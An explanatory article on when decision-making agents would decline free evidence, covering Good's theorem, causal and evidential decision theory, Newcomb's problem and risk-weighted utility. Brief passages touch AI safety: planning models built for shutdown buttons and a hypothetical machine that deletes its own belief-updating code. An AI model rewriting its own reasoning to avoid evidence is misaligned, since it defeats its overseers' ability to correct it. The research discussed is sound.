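# When agents prefer to stop learning about variables they treat as exogenous

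## What it means to treat a variable as exogenous and to stop learning about it

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions by weighing how well each is likely to turn out, such as a person, a firm or a machine. It treats a variable as exogenous when it plans as though nothing it does can change that variable, as farmers do with the weather and shopkeepers with the rate of inflation. The variable usually still matters to the choice, which gives the agent a reason to learn more about it. Under some conditions, though, an agent might prefer to keep its present beliefs about the variable rather than update them, and it might even act, or rewrite its own reasoning, to keep them. Philosophers have studied this possibility through work on the value of evidence, economists through research on people who avoid information, and AI safety researchers through attempts to build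 machines that will let people switch them off.

Suppose a walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella, and a barometer hangs in the hall. Low air pressure makes the barometer's needle drop and also tends to bring rain, but the needle doesn't affect the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits a version of this case to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and draws it as three nodes, with one arrow from air pressure to the barometer and another from air pressure to the storm. To use invented numbers, suppose pressure is low on 25% of days, rain falls on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, and the needle follows the pressure exactly if nobody touches it. The overall chance of rain is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

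### Reading the needle and pushing it

If the walker sees a low needle, her probability of rain rises from 0.3 to 0.9. This step is called conditioning. After she observes B, her new probability of any event A is P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). The needle does not cause rain, but a low needle is evidence of low pressure, which also causes rain, so her beliefs about the pressure, the needle and the rain all change together.

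Now suppose she pushes the needle down with a finger. Nobody would expect rain on that account. Causal modellers write this as do(needle = low) and call it an intervention: they set the variable to a value in the model and cut the arrows that lead into it. In the three-node diagram the joint probability is a product,

P(pressure, needle, rain) = P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(rain | pressure),

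and the intervention replaces the middle factor with certainty that the needle is low. The other two factors stay as they were. So P(rain | do(needle = low)) remains 0.3, while P(rain | needle = low) is 0.9. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) puts the same contrast to work in finding out what causes what. Years of daily records would show that barometer and weather move together, but would leave open which of them drives the other. Moving the needle by hand, and finding the weather unchanged, settles it.

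Pushing the needle also makes the barometer useless as evidence about the pressure. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces the walker with a dog that cannot observe the pressure directly but can touch the barometer, which makes it read high in the next period whatever the pressure. Once the dog has touched the barometer, it cannot use that reading to infer the pressure.

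### Three senses of "exogenous"

The weather is *exogenous* in the sense that the walker cannot affect it, whatever she believes. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies this idea to the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, in which the present state and the agent's action together determine the odds of the next state. In the paper's version, part of the state evolves independently of what the agent does. If the reward is also a sum of two terms, one of which depends only on this exogenous part, the agent can drop that term and still find the best policy. The walker's low spirits on a grey day belong in such a term, so she can ignore them when deciding whether to take an umbrella. She still has to consider the rain, because it affects how useful an umbrella is.

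A person can wrongly believe that she has no effect on a variable. Suppose a walker taps her barometer every morning before reading it, unaware that the needle is loose and that each tap knocks it down a little. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, call outcomes "subjectively exogenous" when each hypothesis the agent entertains gives the same distribution of outcomes whatever the action (pₐ = pₐ′ for all actions a and a′). When actions do affect outcomes, they call the mistake causation neglect. An agent who makes this mistake does not stop learning, but updates by Bayes' rule as if the outcomes were repeated draws from one fixed distribution. The walker may well form an accurate idea of how often her needle reads low, but she will never attribute the low readings to her tapping.

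Her model is misspecified, meaning that it assigns zero probability to the way the world really works. Conditioning cannot fix this, because a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, treat this as a general problem for agents that are part of the world they reason about, because such agents are smaller than their environment and cannot model it exactly.

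Finally, designers can make an agent hold a variable fixed while it plans, regardless of what it knows about that variable. The agent may correctly predict that the variable will change, and even that its own actions will change it, and still choose its actions as if the variable would stay the same.

### Planning with one model and predicting with another

An agent built like that needs two sets of probabilities, one in its predictive model for forecasting what will actually happen, and one in its planning model for comparing its actions, including any variable it sets by intervention. The walker uses the same probabilities for both, as most textbook agents do.

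*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) separates what an agent learns from what it assumes when planning. Each agent in the paper records its observations, and a learning system turns the record into a function that predicts how the environment will respond to each action. At every time step, the agent uses this function to construct a "planning world", works out the best policy there, and carries out that policy's action in the real world. An ordinary agent's planning world is as accurate as the learning system can make it, but Holtman deliberately makes it inaccurate. One agent plans only a set number of steps ahead, although it will go on acting indefinitely, so it never pursues long-term schemes. Another plans as if the goals its operators have entered at a terminal will stay in force, even when it predicts that they will enter new ones. Safety researchers have applied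 the same idea to shutdown buttons.

Suppose the walker sends a robot on her errands, and its designers have written do(rain = no) into its planning model. When the needle drops, the robot's predictive model gives a 0.9 chance of rain, and the robot reports that figure to anyone who asks for a forecast. It still leaves the umbrella at home, because it compares its actions by how they would turn out on a dry day.

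The two models can differ in more than the variable the designers fixed. In the robot's planning model, low pressure and dry streets always go together, unlike in the real world. *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises a more serious objection of this kind to AI designs that plan by a causal counterfactual. Such an AI ignores most of the actual probability, so it forms strange beliefs about how a button press correlates with what the humans intend and do.

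### What a look is worth

Suppose the walker's payoff is 100 for a dry walk with her hands free, 0 for a soaking, and 60 for carrying the umbrella in any weather. If she doesn't check the barometer, she leaves the umbrella, because her expected payoff is 70 without it and 60 with it. If she checks, she takes the umbrella when the needle is low (60 against 10) and leaves it otherwise (90 against 60). Her expected payoff is then 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 90 = 82.5, so checking is worth 12.5.

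The value of information is exactly this difference: expected utility when choosing after an observation, minus expected utility when choosing without it. Let e range over the possible observations and h over the states that matter, and let u(a, h) be the utility of action a in state h. Then

VOI = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ Σₕ P(h | e) u(a, h) − maxₐ Σₕ P(h) u(a, h).

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow count a look as "free" only if it meets two conditions. The agent must not spend money or time on it, or miss other opportunities because of it. The look must also not affect the events on which the success of the choice depends, though it may affect the agent's beliefs about them.

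*12.4 The Value of Information and Control*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, treats the value of information as the most utility the agent should give up to get it. According to the textbook, this value is never negative, because at worst the agent can ignore what it sees. The statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem to this effect, from premises that some philosophers dispute. The same section includes a fire-alarm example that shows how much the dog's mistake can lower expected utility. An agent that can make or prevent smoke, without seeing whether there is a fire, has an expected utility of −23.2, compared with −22.6 for one that leaves the smoke alone, because smoke that the agent controls is no longer a sign of fire.

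The probabilities in the formula have to come from one of the agent's two models. Looking is itself an action, so the agent uses its planning model to calculate the value of looking. For the errand robot that value is zero, because its designers have set the rain to "no" and it will leave the umbrella behind whatever the barometer reads. The same look is worth 12.5 to the walker. A value of zero makes the robot indifferent, so it has no reason to look but would not give up anything to avoid looking. An agent prefers ignorance only if it gives looking a value below zero.

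### Two ways to weigh what an act cannot change

Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities belong in an expected-utility sum when the agent's own act is a clue to something that the act cannot change. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two main theories so that they differ in a single term. K stands for the factors upstream of the act A, meaning everything the act does not influence, and C for the factors downstream of it:

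Evidential: V(A) = Σ_K Pr(K | A) Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) u(K, C, A)

Causal: U(A) = Σ_K Pr(K) Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) u(K, C, A)

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Under evidential decision theory, it chooses the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen.

Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which evidential and causal expected payoffs favor different choices. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential expected payoff is $990,000 for taking only the opaque box and $11,000 for taking both. In the causal calculation, the probability that the opaque box contains the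 million is the same for either choice, so the expected payoff is $1,000 higher for taking both, whatever that probability is.

An agent that treats K as exogenous weights it by the unconditional probability Pr(K), which is the same for every act. An evidential agent may accept that it has no effect on K and still give K a different weight for different acts. The two kinds of agent normally agree about the barometer, because pushing the needle is not evidence of low pressure. They could disagree if low pressure made people fidgety without their noticing it. Pushing the needle would then be evidence of bad weather, though not a cause of it, and an evidential agent would count that against pushing.

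### Four ways to stop learning

The easiest way to stop learning about a variable is to avoid observing it. The walker can pass the barometer without looking at it, or jam the needle so that it no longer shows the pressure. People also avoid much more important information. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews a large body of research on this behavior, and counts avoidance as active only if the person knows the information is available and would pass it up even if it were free.

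Someone can ignore information she has already seen in two ways. She may update her belief without changing her choice, as when the walker accepts that rain is now 90% likely and still goes out without the umbrella. The textbook argument that information never has negative value relies on this kind of ignoring. She may also fail to update her belief. In one experiment that Golman and colleagues describe, participants named the price they would pay for a gamble and then received news about the limits on their chance of winning. They raised their price after good news but did not change it when the news lowered their best possible odds.

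Freezing a belief by self-modification goes further. An agent that locks in a belief or a choice arranges for it not to respond to evidence that would otherwise change it. For example, a machine with access to its own code could delete the step that revises its estimated chance of rain. The walker who ignores the barometer today can look tomorrow, and a cloudburst will change her mind even if she doesn't, whereas a frozen belief would stay the same through the cloudburst. Isaacs and Levinstein distinguish this kind of manipulation from avoiding bad news. Their example, from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, is a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. They think it foolish to manipulate one's beliefs so directly, and they hold that even evidential decision theory does not recommend it.

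Beliefs can also stop changing while an agent is still learning. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) describes a seller who thinks demand follows one of two curves, but it follows neither. She can charge a high, middle or low price. The high price is best if the first curve is right, but when she charges it, her profits are closer to what the second curve implies. When she charges the low price, they are closer to what the first curve implies. Both curves imply the same profit at the middle price, so nothing she sees there can favour either one. An impatient seller ends up charging the middle price permanently, believing each curve has a probability of one half. She chooses that price for its immediate profit, without turning away from any evidence or tampering with her own reasoning.

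Her unchanging belief therefore reflects no preference about what to know. Declining to look, ignoring and freezing are things an agent does, so they can reflect such a preference, but they need not. People also walk past barometers because they are late. What an agent would give up to stay ignorant is better evidence of a preference. In a study by Ganguly and Tasoff that Golman and colleagues review, 5% of participants were willing to forgo $10 to avoid the result of a test for herpes simplex virus type 1, and 16% to avoid the result for type 2, which most of them thought more serious. Those people may well have disliked the news itself, which would be reason enough to avoid it. It is harder to see why an agent that cares only about what happens, not about how it feels to know, would give up anything to stay ignorant.

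## The view that free evidence is always worth having

I. J. Good published his theorem in 1967, in a three-page note titled "On the Principle of Total Evidence". It answers a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. A bettor knows that the champion jockey will ride a horse named Eclipse, along with many other relevant facts about the race. She can work out one probability of a win from the fact about the jockey alone, and another from everything she knows. Each is correct relative to its evidence, so Ayer asked why she should bet by the second. Good answered that she can expect to do better that way. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the same idea to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

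According to the theorem, an agent that can observe something for free before choosing should expect to do at least as well by observing first as by choosing at once. It should expect to do strictly better if it assigns some probability to a result that would make a different choice better.

### The proof

The proof compares the two terms in the formula for the value of information, where a stands for an act, h for a state and e for a result of the observation. The first term, for an agent that observes before choosing, is

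Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ Σₕ P(h | e) u(a, h).

Since P(e) · P(h | e) = P(h and e), and P(e) is the same for every act, this equals

Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ P(h and e) u(a, h).

The second term, for an agent that chooses at once, is maxₐ Σₕ P(h) u(a, h). Exactly one result is true, so P(h) is the sum of P(h and e) over all the results, and this term equals

maxₐ Σₑ Σₕ P(h and e) u(a, h).

The two expressions now differ only in the order of "max" and the sum over e. Let a* be the act the agent would choose without first seeing the evidence. For each result e, the best act given e contributes at least as much as a*, because a* is one of the available acts. Summing over the results shows that the sum of the maxima is at least the maximum of the sums, which is the theorem.

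Ahmed and Salow apply this to a bet that wins or loses $1 on a horse called Red Rum. Suppose the bettor gives the horse a 0.5 chance of winning and can first listen to a tipster, who forecasts a win half the time. The chance of a win is 0.8 after a good tip and 0.2 after a bad one. A good tip followed by a win has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the other combinations are calculated the same way. Each cell below shows how much an act taken after one kind of tip contributes to her overall expected payoff.

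| | Good tip | Bad tip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 | 0 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act for each tip | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Betting without hearing the tip is worth 0, and so is staying out. Listening first is worth 0.3, because she can bet after a good tip and stay out after a bad one. Ahmed and Salow compare her to a government that has to set taxes for a whole country. If the government cares only about total income, choosing the best tax regime for each region separately cannot lower that total, since it can still choose the same regime everywhere.

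In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms illustrates the theorem with a graph of the expected payoff of the best available act against a probability. For the horse race, the line is flat at 0 until the chance of a win reaches 0.5 and then climbs to 1, so it bends upward. The tip moves the bettor's probability from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, but the average stays at 0.5. On a line that bends upward, the average height of the outer points (here 0.3) is never below the height at the middle (here 0).

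True evidence can still leave someone worse off on a particular occasion. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to her in any weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, for an average of 7, so she plans to stay in. Then she learns that it isn't raining. Going out now averages 10, so she goes, but the day turns out windy and she gets 6 instead of 8. She couldn't have known this in advance. Before she asks about the rain, she has a two-thirds chance of an option worth 10 and a one-third chance of one worth 8, for an average of about 9.3, which is more than the 8 she would get by staying in without asking.

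### What the proof takes for granted

In the proof, the agent maximizes expected utility, updates by conditioning, and gives the states the same probabilities whichever act it is considering. The possible observations form a partition, so exactly one of them is true and the agent will learn which. Some observations may not fit this last assumption, such as a glance at an unmarked clock that shows only roughly where the hand points.

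The theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will condition on what it sees and then choose the best act by its new probabilities. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. Because this prisoner doesn't expect to condition on the result, the theorem gives him no reason to run the experiment.

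Finally, the observation must leave the agent with the same acts to choose from and must not affect anything the payoffs depend on. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Abbott keeps asking Costello whether a match is still dry. When they need to light it, Costello is sure it is dry because he struck it earlier to check, but that test used up the match.

The theorem can hold even when the agent does not update by conditioning. Someone may learn from a glimpse that she could not put into words, and so have no proposition to condition on. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds if she trusts her later probabilities, meaning that if she supposes they will be P*, her present probability for any claim q is P*(q). Pettigrew proves a version for an agent that is unsure which decision it will use the evidence for, as long as it also conditions on the decision it faces once it finds out.

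Ayer had asked about evidence the bettor already has, whereas the theorem concerns evidence she could gather. Good replied that existing evidence is a kind of record, and that consulting a record is also an observation, usually a nearly free one. His argument therefore counts against ignoring old evidence as well as avoiding new evidence.

### Variables the agent cannot influence

The proof used the same probabilities, P(h and e), for every act on the menu. An agent that treats a variable as exogenous also assigns it the same probabilities whichever act it considers. If it meets the other assumptions too, it has no reason to avoid free evidence about the variable. The walker cannot affect whether it rains, so she expects to choose at least as well about the umbrella if she looks at the barometer first. Because the theorem concerns what the agent expects, it also applies to an agent that wrongly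 thinks it has no influence, though the evidence may in fact leave that agent worse off.

Most agents influence some things and not others. The walker has a large effect on whether she gets wet but none on the rain. Skyrms extends the theorem to causal decision theory, which covers both kinds of variable, provided the observation is informative only about factors upstream of the act. Once those factors are fixed, the observation must not change the odds of any consequence of an act, or how good that consequence would be. The theorem fails for evidential decision theory, under which an agent may turn down a free look into Newcomb's opaque box.

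Pettigrew reports a 2024 result by Michael Nielsen that tightens the link with causal reasoning. Nielsen considers agents that evaluate an act by supposing that they perform it and adjusting their probabilities to fit. The theorem holds for such agents in every decision if and only if they adjust by "imaging" and update by conditioning. Imaging moves each possible world's probability to worlds where the agent performs the act, in proportions that do not depend on how probable any world is. The walker's do(needle = low) works this way. It moves the probability of a dry day with high pressure and a high needle to a dry day with high pressure and a low needle, so the chance of rain does not change.

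### When evidence is worth exactly nothing

Skyrms identifies two cases in which looking brings no gain. Either the agent is already certain what she will see, or the same act will be best whatever she sees. Suppose Red Rum's chance of winning is 0.8 after a good tip, 0.6 after a bad one, and 0.7 overall. Betting without the tip is worth 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. The tip would change her beliefs, but she would bet either way, so hearing it first is also worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

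She would decline the tip if it cost a cent, but she would happily listen if someone paid her a cent, and she would pay nothing to silence the tipster. She is indifferent to the tip and has no wish to stay ignorant. The errand robot is indifferent to the barometer in the same way.

Indifference can still have large effects, because gathering evidence nearly always takes some time or money. An agent that values its observations one at a time may also stop too soon. Suppose it can bet $1 at even odds that two fair coins have landed the same way up. Seeing one coin leaves the chance of a match at one half, so one look is worth nothing by itself, but seeing both coins is worth 50 cents. If each look costs a cent, an agent that considers each look separately will look at neither coin.

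### Preferences that make free evidence unwelcome

Many people's preferences violate the theorem's first assumption, that agents maximize expected utility. An example uses a lottery that draws a whole number from 1 to 100, and four options that pay the following amounts in millions of dollars.

| Option | Number 1 | Numbers 2 to 11 | Numbers 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
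| a₃ | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| a₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer a₁ to a₂ and a₄ to a₃, but no expected-utility maximizer can have both preferences. This is the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais. If the number is above 11, a₁ pays the same as a₂ and a₃ the same as a₄, so those numbers don't affect either comparison. For the remaining numbers, both choices are between a likely 5 million and a sure 1 million. The independence axiom is the general rule that a preference between two options must not depend on what they pay in cases where they pay the same.

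Suppose someone with Allais's preferences can find out for free, before she chooses, whether the number is above 11. If it is, her options pay the same and she doesn't mind which she has. If it isn't, she faces a choice between a 10-in-11 chance of 5 million and a sure million, whichever pair she was offered. If she would then take the gamble, looking before she chooses between a₃ and a₄ amounts to choosing a₃, which she likes less. If she would take the sure million, looking before she chooses between a₁ and a₂ amounts to choosing a₂, which she also likes less. So in one of the two choices, she expects the free look only to harm her. Ahmed and Salow compare her to a government that cares about equality as well as total income. If such a government sets the best taxes for each region separately, the result for the country may be worse, because this approach ignores gaps between regions.

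The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory, risk-weighted expected utility, on which preferences like these can be rational. List the possible payoffs from worst to best as u₁, u₂ and so on. The agent starts from the worst and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + Σᵢ r(probability of at least uᵢ) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), for i from 2 upward.

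If r(p) = p, the agent maximizes ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a chance of improvement counts for less than its probability, so the agent is cautious. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye uses p² to compare two lotteries.

| Lottery | World 1 (1/6) | World 2 (1/3) | World 3 (1/2) | REU now | REU after ruling out world 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
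| L₂ | −1 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.22 |

With no further evidence, the agent chooses L₁. Suppose it can first find out, for free, whether world 3 is actual. If it is, both lotteries pay 0. If not, the agent will switch to L₂. Looking first therefore has the same payoffs in every world as choosing L₂ outright, which the agent values at 0.14, compared with 0.28 for L₁. The value of looking is −0.14, so the agent would pay to avoid it. An expected-utility maximizer would choose L₂ with or without the evidence, so it would be indifferent to looking first.

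Buchak concluded in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that, in general, an agent should not gather evidence when the gains from good evidence do not make up for the risk of misleading evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even when the goal is to form accurate beliefs.

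An agent with imprecise probabilities, which uses a range of values because it cannot settle on one, can have the same trouble. Pettigrew discusses Daniel Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls, in which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A bettor chooses between a bet that pays £1 million if the ball drawn is yellow or black and one that pays the same if it is yellow or red. The chance of yellow or black is exactly 2/3, but the chance of yellow or red could be anything from 1/3 to 1. If she follows Γ-maximin, a cautious rule, she picks the bet with the best worst-case expectation, which is yellow or black.

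She is then offered a free look at whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3 and the chance of red between 1/3 and 1, so she will switch to the bet that includes red. Looking first therefore has the same payoffs as betting on yellow or red from the start. Its worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 instead of 2/3, so she will refuse to look. Ye notes that Bradley and Steele defend another rule for imprecise probabilities, which eases the conflict by excluding only dominated options. If an option is excluded only when another does better on every candidate probability, neither of these bets excludes the other, and she may look or not.

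### Whether refusing evidence is a mistake

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that anyone who violates the independence axiom will decline free information in some choice. Wakker holds that a good theory of decision should never have this result, and so treats it as a reason to keep the axiom.

The refusal can also cost money. Suppose someone prefers a₄ to a₃, but would switch to a₃ on learning that the number is 11 or lower. A bookie offers to tell her for free whether it is, or to let her choose in ignorance for $1. She pays the dollar and takes a₄, although a₄ was available for free. Ahmed and Salow collect several answers to this argument without endorsing them. One is that no bookies know her preferences and sell ignorance, and that she would avoid them if they did. Another is that it is doubtful she could have had a₄ for free, since after a free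 look she would have chosen a₃ whenever the difference mattered. Some philosophers add that rationality governs a person at each moment, not over a lifetime. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma can both choose rationally and still both do worse than they could have, and her earlier and later selves may be in the same position. She pays the dollar knowingly, to avoid an outcome she likes less, so the case shows at most that having her preferences can cost her money.

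A defender of the axiom could leave out the bookie and argue directly that it is sensible to take free evidence. Ahmed and Salow reply that this assumes the point in dispute. Partial evidence can move a person's probabilities away from the truth as well as toward it, and people who differ over risk will differ over whether the likely gain justifies the risk. They also point to an awkward consequence of expected utility. If someone values each extra dollar less than the last and, at any level of wealth, declines an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, she must also decline an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. Wakker grants that his own argument may look circular, because he attributes other reasons for declining information, such as fear of bad news, to features that the model leaves out.

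The dispute concerns only partial evidence. Schlee's *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* shows that perfect information never has negative value, even for agents who violate independence, if they satisfy a weak dominance axiom. In Ye's example, an agent that learned which world was actual would collect 2, 4 or 0. These payoffs are at least as high in every world as those of either lottery, and their risk-weighted value is 0.72. The same agent refuses the partial evidence only because it foresees that it would then switch to L₂. If it could commit to L₁ whatever it learned, the evidence would do it no harm.

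## The view that an agent should avoid evidence its later self will misuse

Good's theorem assumes that the agent will make good use of what it learns. An agent may doubt this even if it expects to be rational at every step. Suppose it now sees a link between some variable and a choice it will make later, so that choosing one way would be evidence that the variable has a good value. If it learns the value first, its later self will treat the variable as fixed and choose as if there were no link. The earlier self expects this to lead to a worse outcome, so if it cannot bind its later self, it may do better not to learn the value.

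### A free look into the opaque box

The clearest case comes from Newcomb's problem. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 only if a predictor with a 99% record predicted that the agent would leave behind the $1,000 in a transparent box. An evidential agent leaves the $1,000 because, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), doing so is evidence that the opaque box holds the $1,000,000.

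In Skyrms's version, the agent may look into the opaque box for free before choosing, and the predictor is just as accurate about people given this option. If the agent sees the million, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box pays $1,000,000. If it sees an empty box, taking both pays $1,000 and taking only the opaque box pays nothing. So the agent will take both boxes whatever it sees. Evidential decision theory recommends this, since the choice is no longer evidence about contents the agent has already seen. But the predictor has probably foreseen that choice and left the opaque box empty.

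| | Box full | Box empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look, take the opaque box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 | 0.01 × $0 | $990,000 |
| Look, then take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 | 0.99 × $1,000 | $11,000 |

Looking therefore has a value of −$979,000, so the agent would pay up to $979,000 to avoid it. A causal agent would pay nothing, because it takes both boxes whether or not it looks and expects the same amount either way.

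The proof of Good's theorem assumes that each state has the same probability whichever act the agent considers, which is false for an evidential agent in Newcomb's problem. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a post on a philosophy blog, considers avoiding this by defining the states as "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", whose probabilities don't depend on what the agent does. The agent then seems to satisfy the premise, but the proof still gives the wrong answer. An agent that intends to take the opaque box unseen is 99% sure that the box is full. When the proof uses that probability, the value of looking comes out as 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. The true evidential value is $11,000, because if the agent looks, the box is probably empty. The theorem's other premises hold, since the agent conditions on what it sees, picks the best act afterward, and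 doesn't change the box's contents by looking.

### Ignorance as a substitute for commitment

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version in which the experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. The predictor foresees both whether the agent will pay and which boxes it will take. An evidential agent pays. Isaacs and Levinstein criticize evidential decision theory, but they do not count this case heavily against it. The agent would much rather keep its dollar and commit its later self to taking only the opaque box, whatever it sees. It pays to avoid the information only because it cannot make that commitment.

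The agent's position is close to that of Ulysses, whom Skyrms discusses in another context. Ulysses expects the sirens' song to convince him, falsely, that the rocks are harmless, so he arranges not to hear it and to be unable to act on it if he does. But the agent in Newcomb's problem trusts its later beliefs completely, since whatever it sees in the box will really be there, and distrusts only the choice it will base on them.

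Critics reply that a sound theory would not leave an agent at odds with itself in this way. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions, and that evidential decision theory breaks this rule while causal decision theory keeps it. Someone who takes only the opaque box knows in advance that, once she sees what was in it, she will wish she had taken the other box too. Evidential theorists usually answer that people like her tend to end up rich. Causal theorists respond that she should be compared with people whose opaque box had the same contents as hers, and that among them, those who take both boxes do better whether the opaque box is full or empty.

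Another defense, from the philosopher Ellery Eells, would remove the $979,000. Eells argued that the prediction and the choice both come from the agent's beliefs and desires, and that the agent can sense their influence before it acts. Once it takes them into account, its choice gives it no further evidence about the box, so it should take both boxes and loses nothing by looking. Isaacs and Levinstein think it unclear whether this works in Newcomb's problem. Skyrms objects that attending to one's own inclinations also gathers free evidence. An evidential agent may expect to lose by this, just as it expects to lose by looking into the box, and so might refuse to introspect.

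*Can you control the past?* is sympathetic to evidential decision theory, and tentatively suggests that any attractive version of it must require the agent to follow the policy it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what it now knows. Such an agent would not need to pay to avoid evidence.

### The Adversarial Offer

Causal agents can also distrust their later selves. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, imagine a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

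Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller expected him to buy the first box, the second box, or neither. The first box holds money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ sum to 1, the two add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has at least a 50% chance of holding $3. A causal buyer cannot affect yesterday's prediction, so he expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, and he buys.

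But whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted this and left that box empty. His expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. An evidential buyer works this out for each box and buys neither.

Now suppose the sale is on Tuesday and the seller made her prediction on Sunday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The causal buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday. On Monday he treats that purchase as an event to forecast rather than an act to choose, so he considers the link between the box he will buy and the box she left empty. He expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday, so he pays the $0.20. He is then certain to lose money, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

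As in Newcomb's problem, the Monday buyer sees a link that the Tuesday buyer will ignore, but he pays to avoid an option rather than evidence. He would learn nothing between Monday and Tuesday, so canceling the sale does not keep him ignorant of anything. More evidence would help him, because at least one box always holds $3. If he could see inside, he would buy a full box and gain $2, and the seller could not keep up her record of accurate predictions. The case therefore gives an agent a reason to limit its later self's options, but not its later self's knowledge.

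### How causal theorists reply

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, if she adjusts the prize. With 55% accuracy, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer would still expect to gain at least $0.05 by buying one of them, but would lose about $0.055 on average. People are predictable enough for this. One online program that plays rock-paper-scissors had won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. A buyer could protect himself by tossing a coin that the seller could not predict. But under causal decision theory, tossing a coin is never strictly better than simply choosing, and a seller who could see him toss it could empty both boxes.

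Others might accept the loss but deny that it counts against the theory, because a person's point of view changes over time. Suppose the prediction in Newcomb's problem will depend on a brain scan. Before the scan, a causal agent would pay to commit itself to taking only the opaque box, but after the scan it takes both. An evential agent also changes its mind when it sees what is in the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer think both changes are defensible, because after the scan the causal agent can no longer influence the contents of the box, and after seeing the contents the evidential agent can no longer get good news by its choice. Nothing like that happens to the buyer between Monday and Tuesday, and his view changes only because he is now making the choice he had been forecasting.

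The fault also seems to lie with the Tuesday buyer. If he reasoned evidentially on Monday but knew he would reason causally on Tuesday, he would still pay the $0.20.

A third reply is to amend the theory. Some causal theorists require an act to be "ratifiable", meaning that the act still looks best once the agent knows it is about to choose it. None of the buyer's three options passes. If he knows he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he knows he will buy neither, both look worth buying. Another amendment lets him use a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst case. He would then buy neither box, but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. However, a rule of this kind led the bettor at Ellsberg's urn to refuse a free look at the ball. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the Adversarial Offer is a "devastating counterexample" to causal decision theory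 in its usual form.

### When causal agents refuse to look

In some cases, a causal agent does turn down free evidence. In one from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the agent must take either a black box or a white one. A psychologist has worked out which box it would take without any evidence about them, and has put $1 in that box and nothing in the other. Someone who saw where the dollar went offers the agent a note naming the box, and the agent is 90% confident that the note is right. If the agent doesn't read the note, it can expect to get the dollar, whichever box it takes. If it reads the note, it will follow it and can expect only $0.90, so it prefers not to read it.

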